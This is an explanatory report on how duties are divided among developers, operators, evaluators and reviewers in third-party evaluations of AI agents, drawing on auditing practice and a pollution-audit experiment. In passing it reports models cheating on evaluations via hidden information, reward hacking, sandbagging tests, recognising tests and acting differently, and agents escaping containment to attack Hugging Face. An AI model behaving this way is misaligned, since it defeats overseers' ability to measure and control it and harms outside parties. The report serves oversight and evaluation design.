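# Separation of duties and governance in third-party evaluations of AI agents

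## What a third-party evaluation of an AI agent involves

A third-party evaluation of an AI agent is an assessment of the agent by an organisation other than the company that built it. An AI agent is a language model joined to software and tools that let it take many steps towards a goal. It can write and run programs, search the web, edit files and send messages without a person directing each step. Evaluators examine what the agent can do, whether it behaves as its developer intends and whether its safeguards work. Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model. Governments, customers and the public also use them, because most other evidence about these systems comes from the companies that sell them.

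Nearly all third-party evaluations rely on private agreements. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), who propose a system of independent audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that developers usually grant access to non-public information through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an evaluation. The parties therefore negotiate who does what each time.

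### The parties

Third-party evaluations of AI agents commonly involve five roles. The developer built the model and controls access to it. The operator runs the agent and the environment it works in. The evaluator designs or chooses the tests, interprets the results and reports them. A reviewer who took no part in running the evaluation checks it. A funder pays for the staff and for the computing the agent uses.

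One organisation often fills several of these roles. In most pre-release tests, the evaluator is also the operator. Sometimes the developer is also the funder. CNBC (2026) reported that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for the staff who test safeguards inside Anthropic. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Even an evaluator that refuses developers' money may depend on them for free services. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the best-known nonprofit in the field, is funded mainly by donations and has taken no funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free tokens from them. Tokens are the units of text by which developers charge for their models.

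### From contract to report

A third-party evaluation begins with a contract. Outside testers of OpenAI's models sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes illustrative excerpts from the terms. Under these terms, the outputs of any unreleased model and anything the evaluator (the "Supplier") discovers by using it are OpenAI's confidential information, and the evaluator must obtain written approval before publishing.

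Next the developer grants access. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI gave outside teams early checkpoints (snapshots of the model saved during training), selected internal results and, for some tests, versions with fewer safeguards. Several teams could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This may be the only evidence that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test. The choice of snapshot matters because a result from an early checkpoint describes a model the public will never use, and further training may add skills after the evaluator has finished. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys companies' safety practices, that assessors of its earlier model o3 received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

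Then someone has to build the agent's working environment. A list of questions may be enough to test a chatbot, but an agent needs a computer, usually a virtual one that the operator can wipe and restart. The computer contains the files, programs and accounts the task requires and is isolated from everything else. The agent also needs a harness, the software that passes the model its instructions, carries out its commands and returns the results. The operator sets limits on time, steps and spending.

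In a run, the model is given a goal, issues a command and uses the output to choose its next command. This loop continues until the model marks the task as finished or hits a limit. Operators repeat each task because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The harness logs the full run in a transcript, including the prompts, outputs, tool calls and results.

Scoring usually starts from the end state, such as whether the program passed its tests or whether the agent found the planted file. A script can check this, but not how the agent got there. METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on hard evaluations by accessing hidden information that helped it finish them, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. The script would count such runs as successes, so somebody has to read the transcripts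 and decide which passes to disallow.

The evaluator then writes up its findings. Developers often include a summary in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model, and some evaluators publish the full report on their own sites. The developer normally sees the draft before publication. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and lists METR's report on GPT-5 among those it reviewed. A developer that does this takes on part of the reviewer's role for a report about its own product.

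Evaluators can have only days to do all of this. In 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model but got four. It reduced the scope of its assessment. NPR took the figures from a disclosure that SecureBio made under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for independent evaluations. The standard states that at least 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

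### Why agents need more governance than question-and-answer tests

In a question-and-answer test, an evaluator sends a model a batch of prompts, collects the replies and compares them with a key. Mistakes are easy to correct because whoever finds one can run the test again, and a bad answer harms nobody because it is only stored in a file. Much of this no longer holds when the model can take actions, as an agent does.

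Because an agent works through tools, its score depends on the harness and the environment as well as the model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system to several agents together adds more sources of variance at each step. Whoever chooses the harness therefore influences the score, and a poor harness can make a dangerous model look harmless.

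Runs also last longer. According to Business Standard, METR found that the length of the tasks AI systems could complete on their own doubled about every seven months over six years. Longer tasks cost more in computing and produce longer transcripts to read. A spending cap can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded, and an evaluator on a small budget may have to choose between fewer tasks and fewer repeats. If the developer supplies the tokens, it has some influence over that choice.

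An agent can also do damage outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models and datasets. A containment failure can harm an organisation that never agreed to take part, which is a reason to decide before a run who will monitor it and who may stop it.

Evaluation is also difficult because models, whether agents or chatbots, increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them than elsewhere. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, wrote that developers were losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, considered it very difficult to show that results carry over to other settings, but he thought there was fairly strong evidence that current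 systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal.

### First, second and third parties

In product certification, a first-party assessment comes from the maker, a second-party assessment from someone with an interest in the product as a buyer or user, and a third-party assessment from a body independent of both. A developer that tests its own model is making a first-party assessment, and a bank that tries out the model before buying a licence is making a second-party one. METR acts as a third party when it tests the same model before release.

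AI companies use the last term more loosely. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, writes in its report on third-party assessments that one type "can also involve internal assessors" if they are sufficiently independent of the team that did the original work. When OpenAI invites specialists to try out a model and fill in a survey, it counts the survey as third-party assessment. A reader who sees the term in a system card can infer that someone outside the model's own testing team took part, but not whether that person chose the test, ran it or could publish freely.

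### Kinds of engagement

The most familiar kind of third-party evaluation is pre-release testing. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by models, tested it for sabotage, strategic deception and scheming (covertly pursuing a goal other than the one given). According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, the testing involved a comparison of models, including recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints. The findings went into the system card.

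An evaluator can also review a developer's own risk report, which may not require running an agent. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and much other internal data. It judged that the public version understated how fast AI was speeding up the company's research, which it could hardly have done from the public text alone.

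That review was part of a larger assessment that drew on staff interviews and about eleven weeks of data, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

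After an accident, a developer may invite outsiders to establish what happened. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in the end. There were so many records that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than a human researcher. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work. The investigators' candour makes their report easier to assess, but six days on site is little time to investigate a multi-day attack by hundreds of agents.

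Embedded evaluators work inside the developer, in principle with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, with Accenture, in mid-September 2026. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

- Apollo Research examines whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them.
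- Goodfire analyses models during training, chiefly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish what it finds.
- METR assesses alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward.
- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Critics, including Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcome the programme but say it does not provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised.

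Some evaluators need no agreement with a developer. They write a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and run each new model on it once the model is on sale. They keep some or all of the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. Vals AI, a for-profit startup, builds benchmarks of industry-specific work. Evaluators that test only public products can test only what the developer chose to release, with every safeguard in place. Brundage and colleagues call public assessments of this kind valuable but insufficient. The tasks are also not fully secret, since the evaluator normally has to send them to the developer's servers. One protection is zero data retention, a commitment by the developer not to store what a tester sends, which OpenAI has offered to some outside teams.

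### What the outside work is for

The Frontier Model Forum sorts third-party assessments by function. One function is *confirmation*, in which an outsider examines how the developer did its own assessment and whether the conclusions follow. The outsider may re-run the tests, study their design or review the whole argument from evidence to safety claim, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report.

OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious actor could retrain gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, to the level that OpenAI calls "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity. It did the retraining itself and spent several weeks sharing its methods and records of the runs with outside assessors. It adopted some of their recommendations and gave reasons for rejecting others. OpenAI defended this arrangement by arguing that few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure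 for such experiments. That is a fair point, but the Forum concedes that a review of methods cannot catch errors that emerge only when somebody runs the test.

*Robustness* assessments test the developer's safety claims with methods that the outside evaluator designs. The Forum's examples are METR's task suites for autonomous AI research and Apollo's techniques for detecting scheming. The Forum also includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to break the safeguards as an attacker would. The outside tests of GPT-5 were of this type. An answer deserves more confidence if several teams reach it by different methods, although the Forum warns that the quality of outside methods varies.

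*Supplementation* gives the developer expertise or capacity it lacks. OpenAI invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version of GPT-5 that answers any request, even a harmful one. They scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves, compared with a novice. OpenAI used the scores as one input to its release decision. This is close to first-party work with outside help, and the Forum says such engagements focus less on evaluating safety claims than on designing specialised tests or adding capacity. Goodfire's work at OpenAI also seems to be largely supplementation.

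Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go further by verifying a company's claims and judging its safety practices as a whole against outside standards. They place the best current practice at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Both sides have a stake in the matter. The Forum represents developers, and several people who wrote the audit proposal work for organisations that carry out such assessments.

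### How the field grew

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit. OpenAI says it has supported independent testing of early checkpoints since it launched GPT-4 in 2023, and that December ARC Evals became a separate organisation, METR. It had 20 employees by early 2024, when, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, no other safety-testing organisation had partnered with leading AI companies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US government's AI Safety Institute. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported that in February 2025 the institute chose the data company Scale AI as the first outside evaluator to act on its behalf. By July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which joins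 nine countries and the European Union, had written best-practice guidance with third-party evaluators in mind. The Hugging Face attack and the companies' pledges in September 2026 to embed outsiders then drew wide attention to what was still a small industry. That autumn, CNBC reported that METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, and that Vals AI had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 and raised $40 million. METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the laboratories it assesses employ thousands, and Barnes said it was struggling to hire enough researchers.

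## Dividing the duties among operator, evaluator and reviewer

Separation of duties means dividing a process so that no one party can both make a material error or distortion and hide it. When a company pays a supplier, for example, one employee approves the invoice, another sends the money, a third enters the payment in the ledger, and a fourth compares the ledger with the bank statement. An employee who did all four jobs could pay a fictitious supplier and record the payment as rent. With the jobs divided, a thief needs an accomplice. The division also catches honest mistakes, because the person checking the ledger did not make the entries and has no reason to assume they are right.

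Computer security adopted the principle. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes "Separation of Duties" as control AC-5 in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. An organisation that uses AC-5 must identify and document which duties different people should hold, then define system access permissions to match. The permissions matter because a rule against editing the logs achieves little if the engineer can still edit them. NIST adds that staff who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions. It claims only that separation reduces the risk of abuse without collusion, since people who collude can defeat it.

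The parties to an AI agent evaluation authorise the work by agreeing on its scope, access and budget. The operator carries it out, transcripts and scores record it, and a reviewer checks it. The NIST control AC-5 divides such duties among individuals in one organisation, but an evaluation can also divide them among organisations. Two employees of the same evaluator can catch each other's mistakes, but both may want to keep the developer's goodwill. A separate organisation is a better safeguard against this shared interest, although bringing one in takes longer and exposes confidential material to more people.

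Accountants have also defined the parties to an outside check. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a post by the AI auditing firm BABL AI, describes the five parties in ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work. The responsible party owns what is being examined. The measurer, who may also be the responsible party, measures it against criteria. The engaging party commissions the work, the practitioner provides independent assurance, and the intended users rely on the practitioner's report.

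For an AI agent, the developer is the responsible party and usually the engaging party too. In a pre-release test, METR or Apollo Research typically does the measuring. The practitioner is harder to identify. If METR's report is a measurement, often nobody independent has checked it, and if the report is itself the assurance, METR is vouching for its own measurement. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss was closer to the accountants' model, since outsiders reviewed OpenAI's own measurements.

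Some proposals for public oversight divide the work further. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) separates the roles of the body that sets standards, the private organisation that verifies compliance and the body that oversees the verifier.

### Who should hold each duty

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses a responsibility assignment matrix, a table of who does what at each stage of an AI system's life. The table below does the same for a single evaluation of an agent. Its assignments are this report's own synthesis and do not come from any standard.

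| Duty | Who decides | Who acts | Who is consulted | Who must not act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: the questions to answer | Evaluator | Evaluator | Developer, reviewer | Developer |
| Access: model versions and internal records | Developer and evaluator, by contract | Developer | Reviewer | Developer |
| Environment: the agent's computer, tools and harness | Evaluator | Operator | Developer | Operator |
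| Budget: tokens, time and attempts | Evaluator | Funder | Operator, developer | Funder |
| Running the agent | Evaluator, in the test plan | Operator | Developer, on technical faults | Operator |
| Stopping a run | Operator, evaluator or developer | Operator | Reviewer, afterwards | Anyone who wants to restart it |
| Logs: transcripts and system records | Evaluator | Operator, with a live copy to another party | Developer, on confidentiality | Operator |
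| Scoring | Evaluator, by rules set beforehand | A scorer who did not run the agent | Operator, on faults | Developer |
| Review of the scores and conclusions | Reviewer | Reviewer | Scorer, operator, developer | Scorer |
| Publication | Evaluator | Evaluator | Developer, reviewer | Developer |

When the evaluator is also the operator, as in most pre-release tests, different people on its staff need to fill the two roles in the rows that separate them.

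Developers would probably dispute the row on scope. The Frontier Model Forum recommends third-party assessments "where appropriate", and its member companies choose when to commission them and how deep they go. Developers have a reasonable case, because they know which risks their own tests have already covered, and each outside team takes time and adds security risk. But a developer that sets the scope alone can steer an evaluator away from the weakest part of its safety case without changing any results. The evaluator should at least be able to publish the questions it wanted to answer but could not.

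Evaluators find access the hardest duty to share, because the developer controls it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes, in a review of earlier research, that researchers who probe a model risk losing access or facing legal threats. A private evaluator can't compel a developer to hand over a checkpoint, but it can refuse to draw conclusions that its access doesn't support.

As an exception to the general rule, anyone responsible for the run should be able to stop the agent alone, because waiting for a second signature would give a runaway agent more time to do damage. Restarting should require a second person to confirm that the cause is understood and that the interrupted run is still in the record.

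### The operator as sole keeper of the logs

Suppose an evaluator plans 100 runs of an agent on a hacking task. Twenty runs fail when a server in the test environment goes down, so an engineer restarts them and saves the new transcripts over the old ones. In three of the twenty, the agent itself took the server down while looking for a way out of the environment. The report describes 100 orderly runs. The engineer has not lied, but a reviewer who sees only the surviving transcripts cannot tell that anything went wrong. A dishonest engineer could use the same procedure to remove any run that embarrassed the evaluator or the developer.

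The operator's transcripts can be checked against a record of the same events that the operator doesn't control, as bookkeepers check their accounts against a bank statement. When an evaluator runs the agent, the developer often has such a record, because its servers process every prompt and count the tokens. If the surviving transcripts account for 300 million tokens and the developer's servers handled 360 million, a sixth of the usage is missing from the transcripts and somebody has to explain why. The developer needs only the token count, so the comparison need not conflict with a promise not to store what the evaluator sends.

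When the developer runs the agent on its own systems, there is no outside count unless an outsider receives the logs as the run proceeds. The same problem affects evaluators who work on a developer's premises and keep their notes on its laptops. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) accepts that a contract may restrict offsite copies and set rules for storing notes, deleting them or placing them in escrow with a neutral third party. It also warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence or credibility. Where secrecy is a real concern, escrow seems the better compromise because it keeps the notes confidential without letting the developer decide whether to delete them.

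### The developer choosing which runs count

Every evaluation of an agent discards some runs, such as those where a tool fails, the task turns out to be impossible, or the agent gets credit by cheating. Whoever decides which runs to disallow can change the result a great deal. For example, METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, or exploiting a shortcut to score without doing the intended work. Disallowing those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

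METR made that decision, and readers can see how much depends on it. If OpenAI had made it, readers could not have told whether it reflected the company's judgement or its interests. A company prefers the lower figure when it wants to show its model is safe and the higher one when it wants to sell the model as a capable worker.

A developer can get a similar effect without disallowing anything. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes a hypothetical developer that reports fewer trials than it had planned before a launch. If an agent succeeds at a dangerous task in one of ten attempts on average, the chance of seeing no success is about 12% in 20 runs (0.9 to the power of 20) and about 59% in five. A developer that planned 20 runs but stopped after five without a success could truthfully report that the agent never succeeded, and a reader would have to know about the other 15 to see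 how weak the evidence is.

The same essay proposes that third parties run all the benchmarks whose scores appear in model releases, including developers' private tests. Developers would submit those tests to the third parties, and the tests would stay private. Developers would no longer choose the runs, although they would still have written some of the tests.

Developers have information that evaluators need. For example, only the developer may know that it served the wrong checkpoint for an afternoon. The developer should be able to challenge a run and give its reason in writing, preferably before it sees the score. The evaluator can then rule on the challenge and report the result with and without the disputed runs.

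### The scorer reviewing the scores

In a hypothetical task, an agent has to repair a faulty program, and a scoring script marks the task as solved if the repaired program passes its tests. The agent finds the official repair in the program's revision history and copies it. OpenAI includes this flaw in its list of common defects in test environments. The person who wrote the script reviews the result and confirms that the script ran correctly, but misses the mistaken assumption that passing the tests required skill. Someone who makes that assumption while writing the script is likely to make it again while checking the scores.

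A correct score can also mislead. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by placing it in a situation where high scores might lead its developer to remove the tested skill or block the model's deployment. The model still answered correctly. But when Apollo read its reasoning, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. A reviewer who only recounted the correct answers would have missed this evidence that the model may have answered correctly because it recognised the test.

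Two people who read the transcripts separately can estimate how many cases they both missed. Suppose one reader finds 12 runs in which the agent cheated, the other finds 10, and 8 runs appear on both lists. The second reader found 8 of the first reader's 12, or two-thirds. If that reader also found two-thirds of all the runs with cheating, the total is 10 divided by two-thirds, or 15. Together the readers found 14, so about one case probably remains. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It works only if the readers miss cases independently. Readers who share the same training, or who both use the same AI model to pick out suspicious transcripts, will tend to overlook the same runs, which makes the estimate too low.

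### What AEF-1 assigns

AEF-1 is an attempt by evaluators to set minimum conditions for their own work. It belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations. According to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to the network's public launch, the speakers included staff from METR, SecureBio, Transluce and the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, explains how it meets the conditions under five headings:

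- *Access and resources.* SecureBio tests snapshots that are as close as possible to the product, with its tools and safeguards in place. It also requests versions without safety filters or safety training, which show what the model could do if someone got round the safeguards. If it considers its access insufficient, it says so in its public report.
- *Conflicts of interest.* SecureBio takes no funding that depends on its results and allows no developer organisational or financial control over its work. It discloses whether it was paid, along with other possible conflicts.
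- *Analytic autonomy.* SecureBio chooses its methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing of its public reports. Developers see a report in advance so that they can identify confidential business information.
- *Transparent methods and results.* The report names the tests, harnesses, tools and settings, and gives the results. It also describes the model versions and the time available, and how any shortage affected SecureBio's judgement of the risk.
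- *Sensitive information.* SecureBio withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property, but developers have no authority to redact unfavourable findings. It states whether any redactions materially affect the conclusions.

These conditions let the evaluator make most decisions about method, scoring and publication. The developer still provides access, and the evaluator judges whether it was enough. SecureBio does not mention who may halt an agent, who holds the transcripts or whether a second person checks the scores.

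SecureBio has added its own practices to separate the developer from the answer key. It keeps a holdout set of tasks that it shares with nobody and regularly compares how models perform on those tasks and on the rest. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have seen them in training. For the other private tasks, SecureBio withholds the solutions from developers and reports only summary statistics, so that a company cannot work out which tasks to train for. Its contracts also forbid such training. As with AC-5, the protection comes from limiting a party's access as well as from rules about what it may do.

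SecureBio also publishes errata when it finds mistakes or changes its mind. These help later readers, but a correction comes too late if the developer has already used the result to decide whether to release the model.

The conditions rely heavily on disclosure, which evaluators have often neglected. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access. It offers a reporting template that also includes a field for how the work was reviewed. To fill in this field, an evaluator would have to say whether the reviewer had also done the scoring, which is part of the information SecureBio leaves out.

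### What OpenAI's guidance assigns

OpenAI's guidance, published on 29 May 2026, is mostly about the validity of results. OpenAI asks evaluators to state which of three claims they are testing and to choose a harness that suits that claim. To find the most a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest tools, instructions and budget that a capable user would plausibly have. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use either a shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack the relevant adversary could carry out.

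A mismatch can give false reassurance. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget on a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the limit. OpenAI concludes that a score obtained while performance is still rising describes performance at that budget and should not be treated as the model's maximum. It also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success, because an attacker who can afford many attempts may not mind a low success rate.

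OpenAI asks evaluators to review samples in every assessment for problems that distort scores, such as reward hacking, sandbagging, refusals that hide a skill, broken tasks, and tasks the model has already seen. Reports should explain how confirmed cases affected the scoring, which implies that the evaluator decides which runs count.

The developer's role is to advise evaluators and supply material they need. OpenAI shares guidance on getting the best performance from its models. It also provides reasoning traces when an evaluator needs them to assess deception or sandbagging. It asks capability evaluators to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own coding agent.

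A good argument for giving the developer this advisory role is that it knows its models' quirks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, did better on long cyber tasks when the harness condensed earlier material to preserve the relevant context, and an evaluator unaware of this would have understated the danger. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether the developer's advice is complete, and a developer that would rather not cross a danger threshold has some reason to withhold its best techniques. Treating Codex as a minimum is therefore sensible, provided the evaluator also has the time and tokens to try its own harness.

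In its guidance, OpenAI does not assign anyone to stop a run, keep the logs, sign off on the result or decide on publication. It also says that it is not trying to settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment or what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. METR and Apollo have since taken on these questions as embedded evaluators at OpenAI, so the guidance is least developed for some of the company's most ambitious work with outside evaluators.

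The missing guidance on stopping tests looked like a practical problem soon afterwards. On 4 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which a model acted outside the intended boundaries of a test. It attributed them to the combination of test configurations and controls with the models' growing abilities. It also noted that some cyber evaluations deliberately lower a model's safeguards. The evaluator knows how it built the test environment and the developer knows more about what the model can do, so in the table the evaluator designs the environment and consults the developer.

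OpenAI's guidance is mostly about getting a valid measurement, and SecureBio's account of AEF-1 is mostly about keeping developers from influencing one. An evaluator could follow both in full and still let one engineer run the agent, keep the only logs, score the runs and check the scores.

### What a five-person evaluator can do

Five people can share the ten duties. The lead can agree the scope, access and budget with the developer and write the report. One engineer builds the environment and runs the agent. A second engineer receives the transcripts as they are written, in storage the first cannot alter, and watches for problems. A fourth person scores the runs. The fifth re-scores a sample without seeing the original scores and approves the figures in the report.

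The team can swap these jobs for the next evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends rotation to reduce familiarity bias and the risk that a developer gradually captures its evaluators. With rotation, a second engineer will also eventually work with the first one's code and may notice mistakes in it.

Even this may be too much when time is short. SecureBio, for example, had four business days to assess Astra. A team with so little time should first secure the separate copy of the transcripts, because re-scoring can be done months later but lost transcripts can't be recreated once the developer has withdrawn the checkpoint.

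A blind second scoring should come next, but it need not cover every run. If 5% of a large set of scores are wrong, a random sample of 30 has about a 79% chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 60 about a 95% chance. If the team finds an error, it should look further. The sample should be random because a scorer who chooses which runs to check will tend to pick those that looked difficult and miss errors in those that looked easy.

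AI models can read far more transcripts than five people can, and they are useful for choosing which ones a person should read. They are a poor replacement for the second scorer, because the investigators of the Hugging Face attack rated AI models' judgement poorly. If an evaluator uses the developer's own model for this work, the developer's product also helps to judge the developer.

Two small evaluators could instead re-score samples of each other's runs, though confidentiality terms like OpenAI's mean they would have to arrange this in the contract. An evaluator that can't arrange an exchange can at least disclose which duties it combined. A line in the report such as "The engineer who ran the agent also held the only transcripts" shows readers where to be careful.

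The five staff can catch one another's mistakes, but they all lose work if the developer does not invite them back, so they share an incentive to favour it. Rearranging their duties does not change this. An exchange brings in an outside reader whose work does not depend on that invitation. If an evaluator can get an outside reader for only some of its results, it should choose the results that favour the developer.

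## Choosing and paying the evaluator

In a private evaluation, the developer usually decides which outsiders to let in. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* notes experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out their reviews. In many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of the teams that assess it, according to Mother Jones. Security is a legitimate reason to vet people who will see unreleased models, but researchers whom the developer can reject have an incentive to be accommodating.

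### How a conflict can bend a finding

Evaluators of AI agents make many judgement calls, such as when to stop looking for a better harness, which suspicious runs to disallow and whether to call the evidence weak or moderate. A conflict of interest that tilts each of these decisions slightly in the same direction can change a report without anyone lying.

An evaluator that is paid a fee can lose that income if the client goes elsewhere. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the securities they sold, and a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* compares this to AI developers, who can also shop around for a lenient evaluator. Payment can also be less direct, as when OpenAI commissioned the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

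The hope of repeat work may influence an evaluator more than the current fee, which a sensible contract fixes before testing starts. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that an assessor can come to rely on regular contracts from a single company. Suppose one developer supplies 60% of an evaluator's income. If the evaluator lost that developer, it would have to dismiss much of its staff, and the people drafting the report would know this. They probably wouldn't change a score, but they might move a worrying result from the summary to an appendix.

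Free model credits from a developer are payment in kind. The developer can cut them after an unwelcome report without cancelling any contract, and the evaluator then has to buy tokens or make fewer attempts.

Equity ties an evaluator's wealth to the developer's success. Some of the people best able to test advanced models used to work for the companies that build them. Koivula and Tlaie point out that these former employees usually cannot sell their shares for some time. An evaluator with unsold shares could lose money if her findings delayed a release. Shares in a rival company would tempt her to be too harsh.

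An evaluator's other business with the developer can be worth far more than the evaluation. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. A possible sale of the evaluator creates a similar problem, because the owners of a small evaluator could earn more from the sale than from decades of testing. Mowshowitz relays a report by the news outlet The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in favour of its independence.

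An evaluator's past job or hopes for a future one can compromise her independence. An evaluator who used to work for the developer may be judging systems she helped to build, and one who hopes to work there next has a reason to impress its managers.

Shared friends and beliefs are the hardest ties to declare because they leave few records. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Friendship can make an evaluator slow to suspect bad faith. An evaluator who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may read an ambiguous transcript as evidence of scheming, while one who admires a developer's stated caution may give the developer the benefit of the doubt. But people who know a company well also know what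 to ask about.

### The Gujarat experiment

A field experiment on factory pollution provides unusually direct evidence that such incentives change what auditors report. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for two years. Their sample contained 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, and they chose about half at random for the new arrangement. It had four parts:

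- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Plants under the old rules reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, well below the estimated cost of a proper audit.
- Independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Their visits were unannounced and typically came about ten days after the audit.
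- In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges visited a sample of plants under the old rules, where auditors had not expected any checks. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates from boilers, they reported 7% of plants above the limit, whereas the colleges found 59%. The auditors seem to have favoured numbers that would attract no attention. They placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, where the colleges found 19%.

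The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, which left roughly 5% of readings falsely reported as compliant. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less, although the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

Some auditing firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

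Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, they could not measure the effect of each part. They argue that the parts support one another. Without checks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. With checks but no random assignment, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy, since the pollution they reported under the new arrangement jumped when that pay began. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have contributed.

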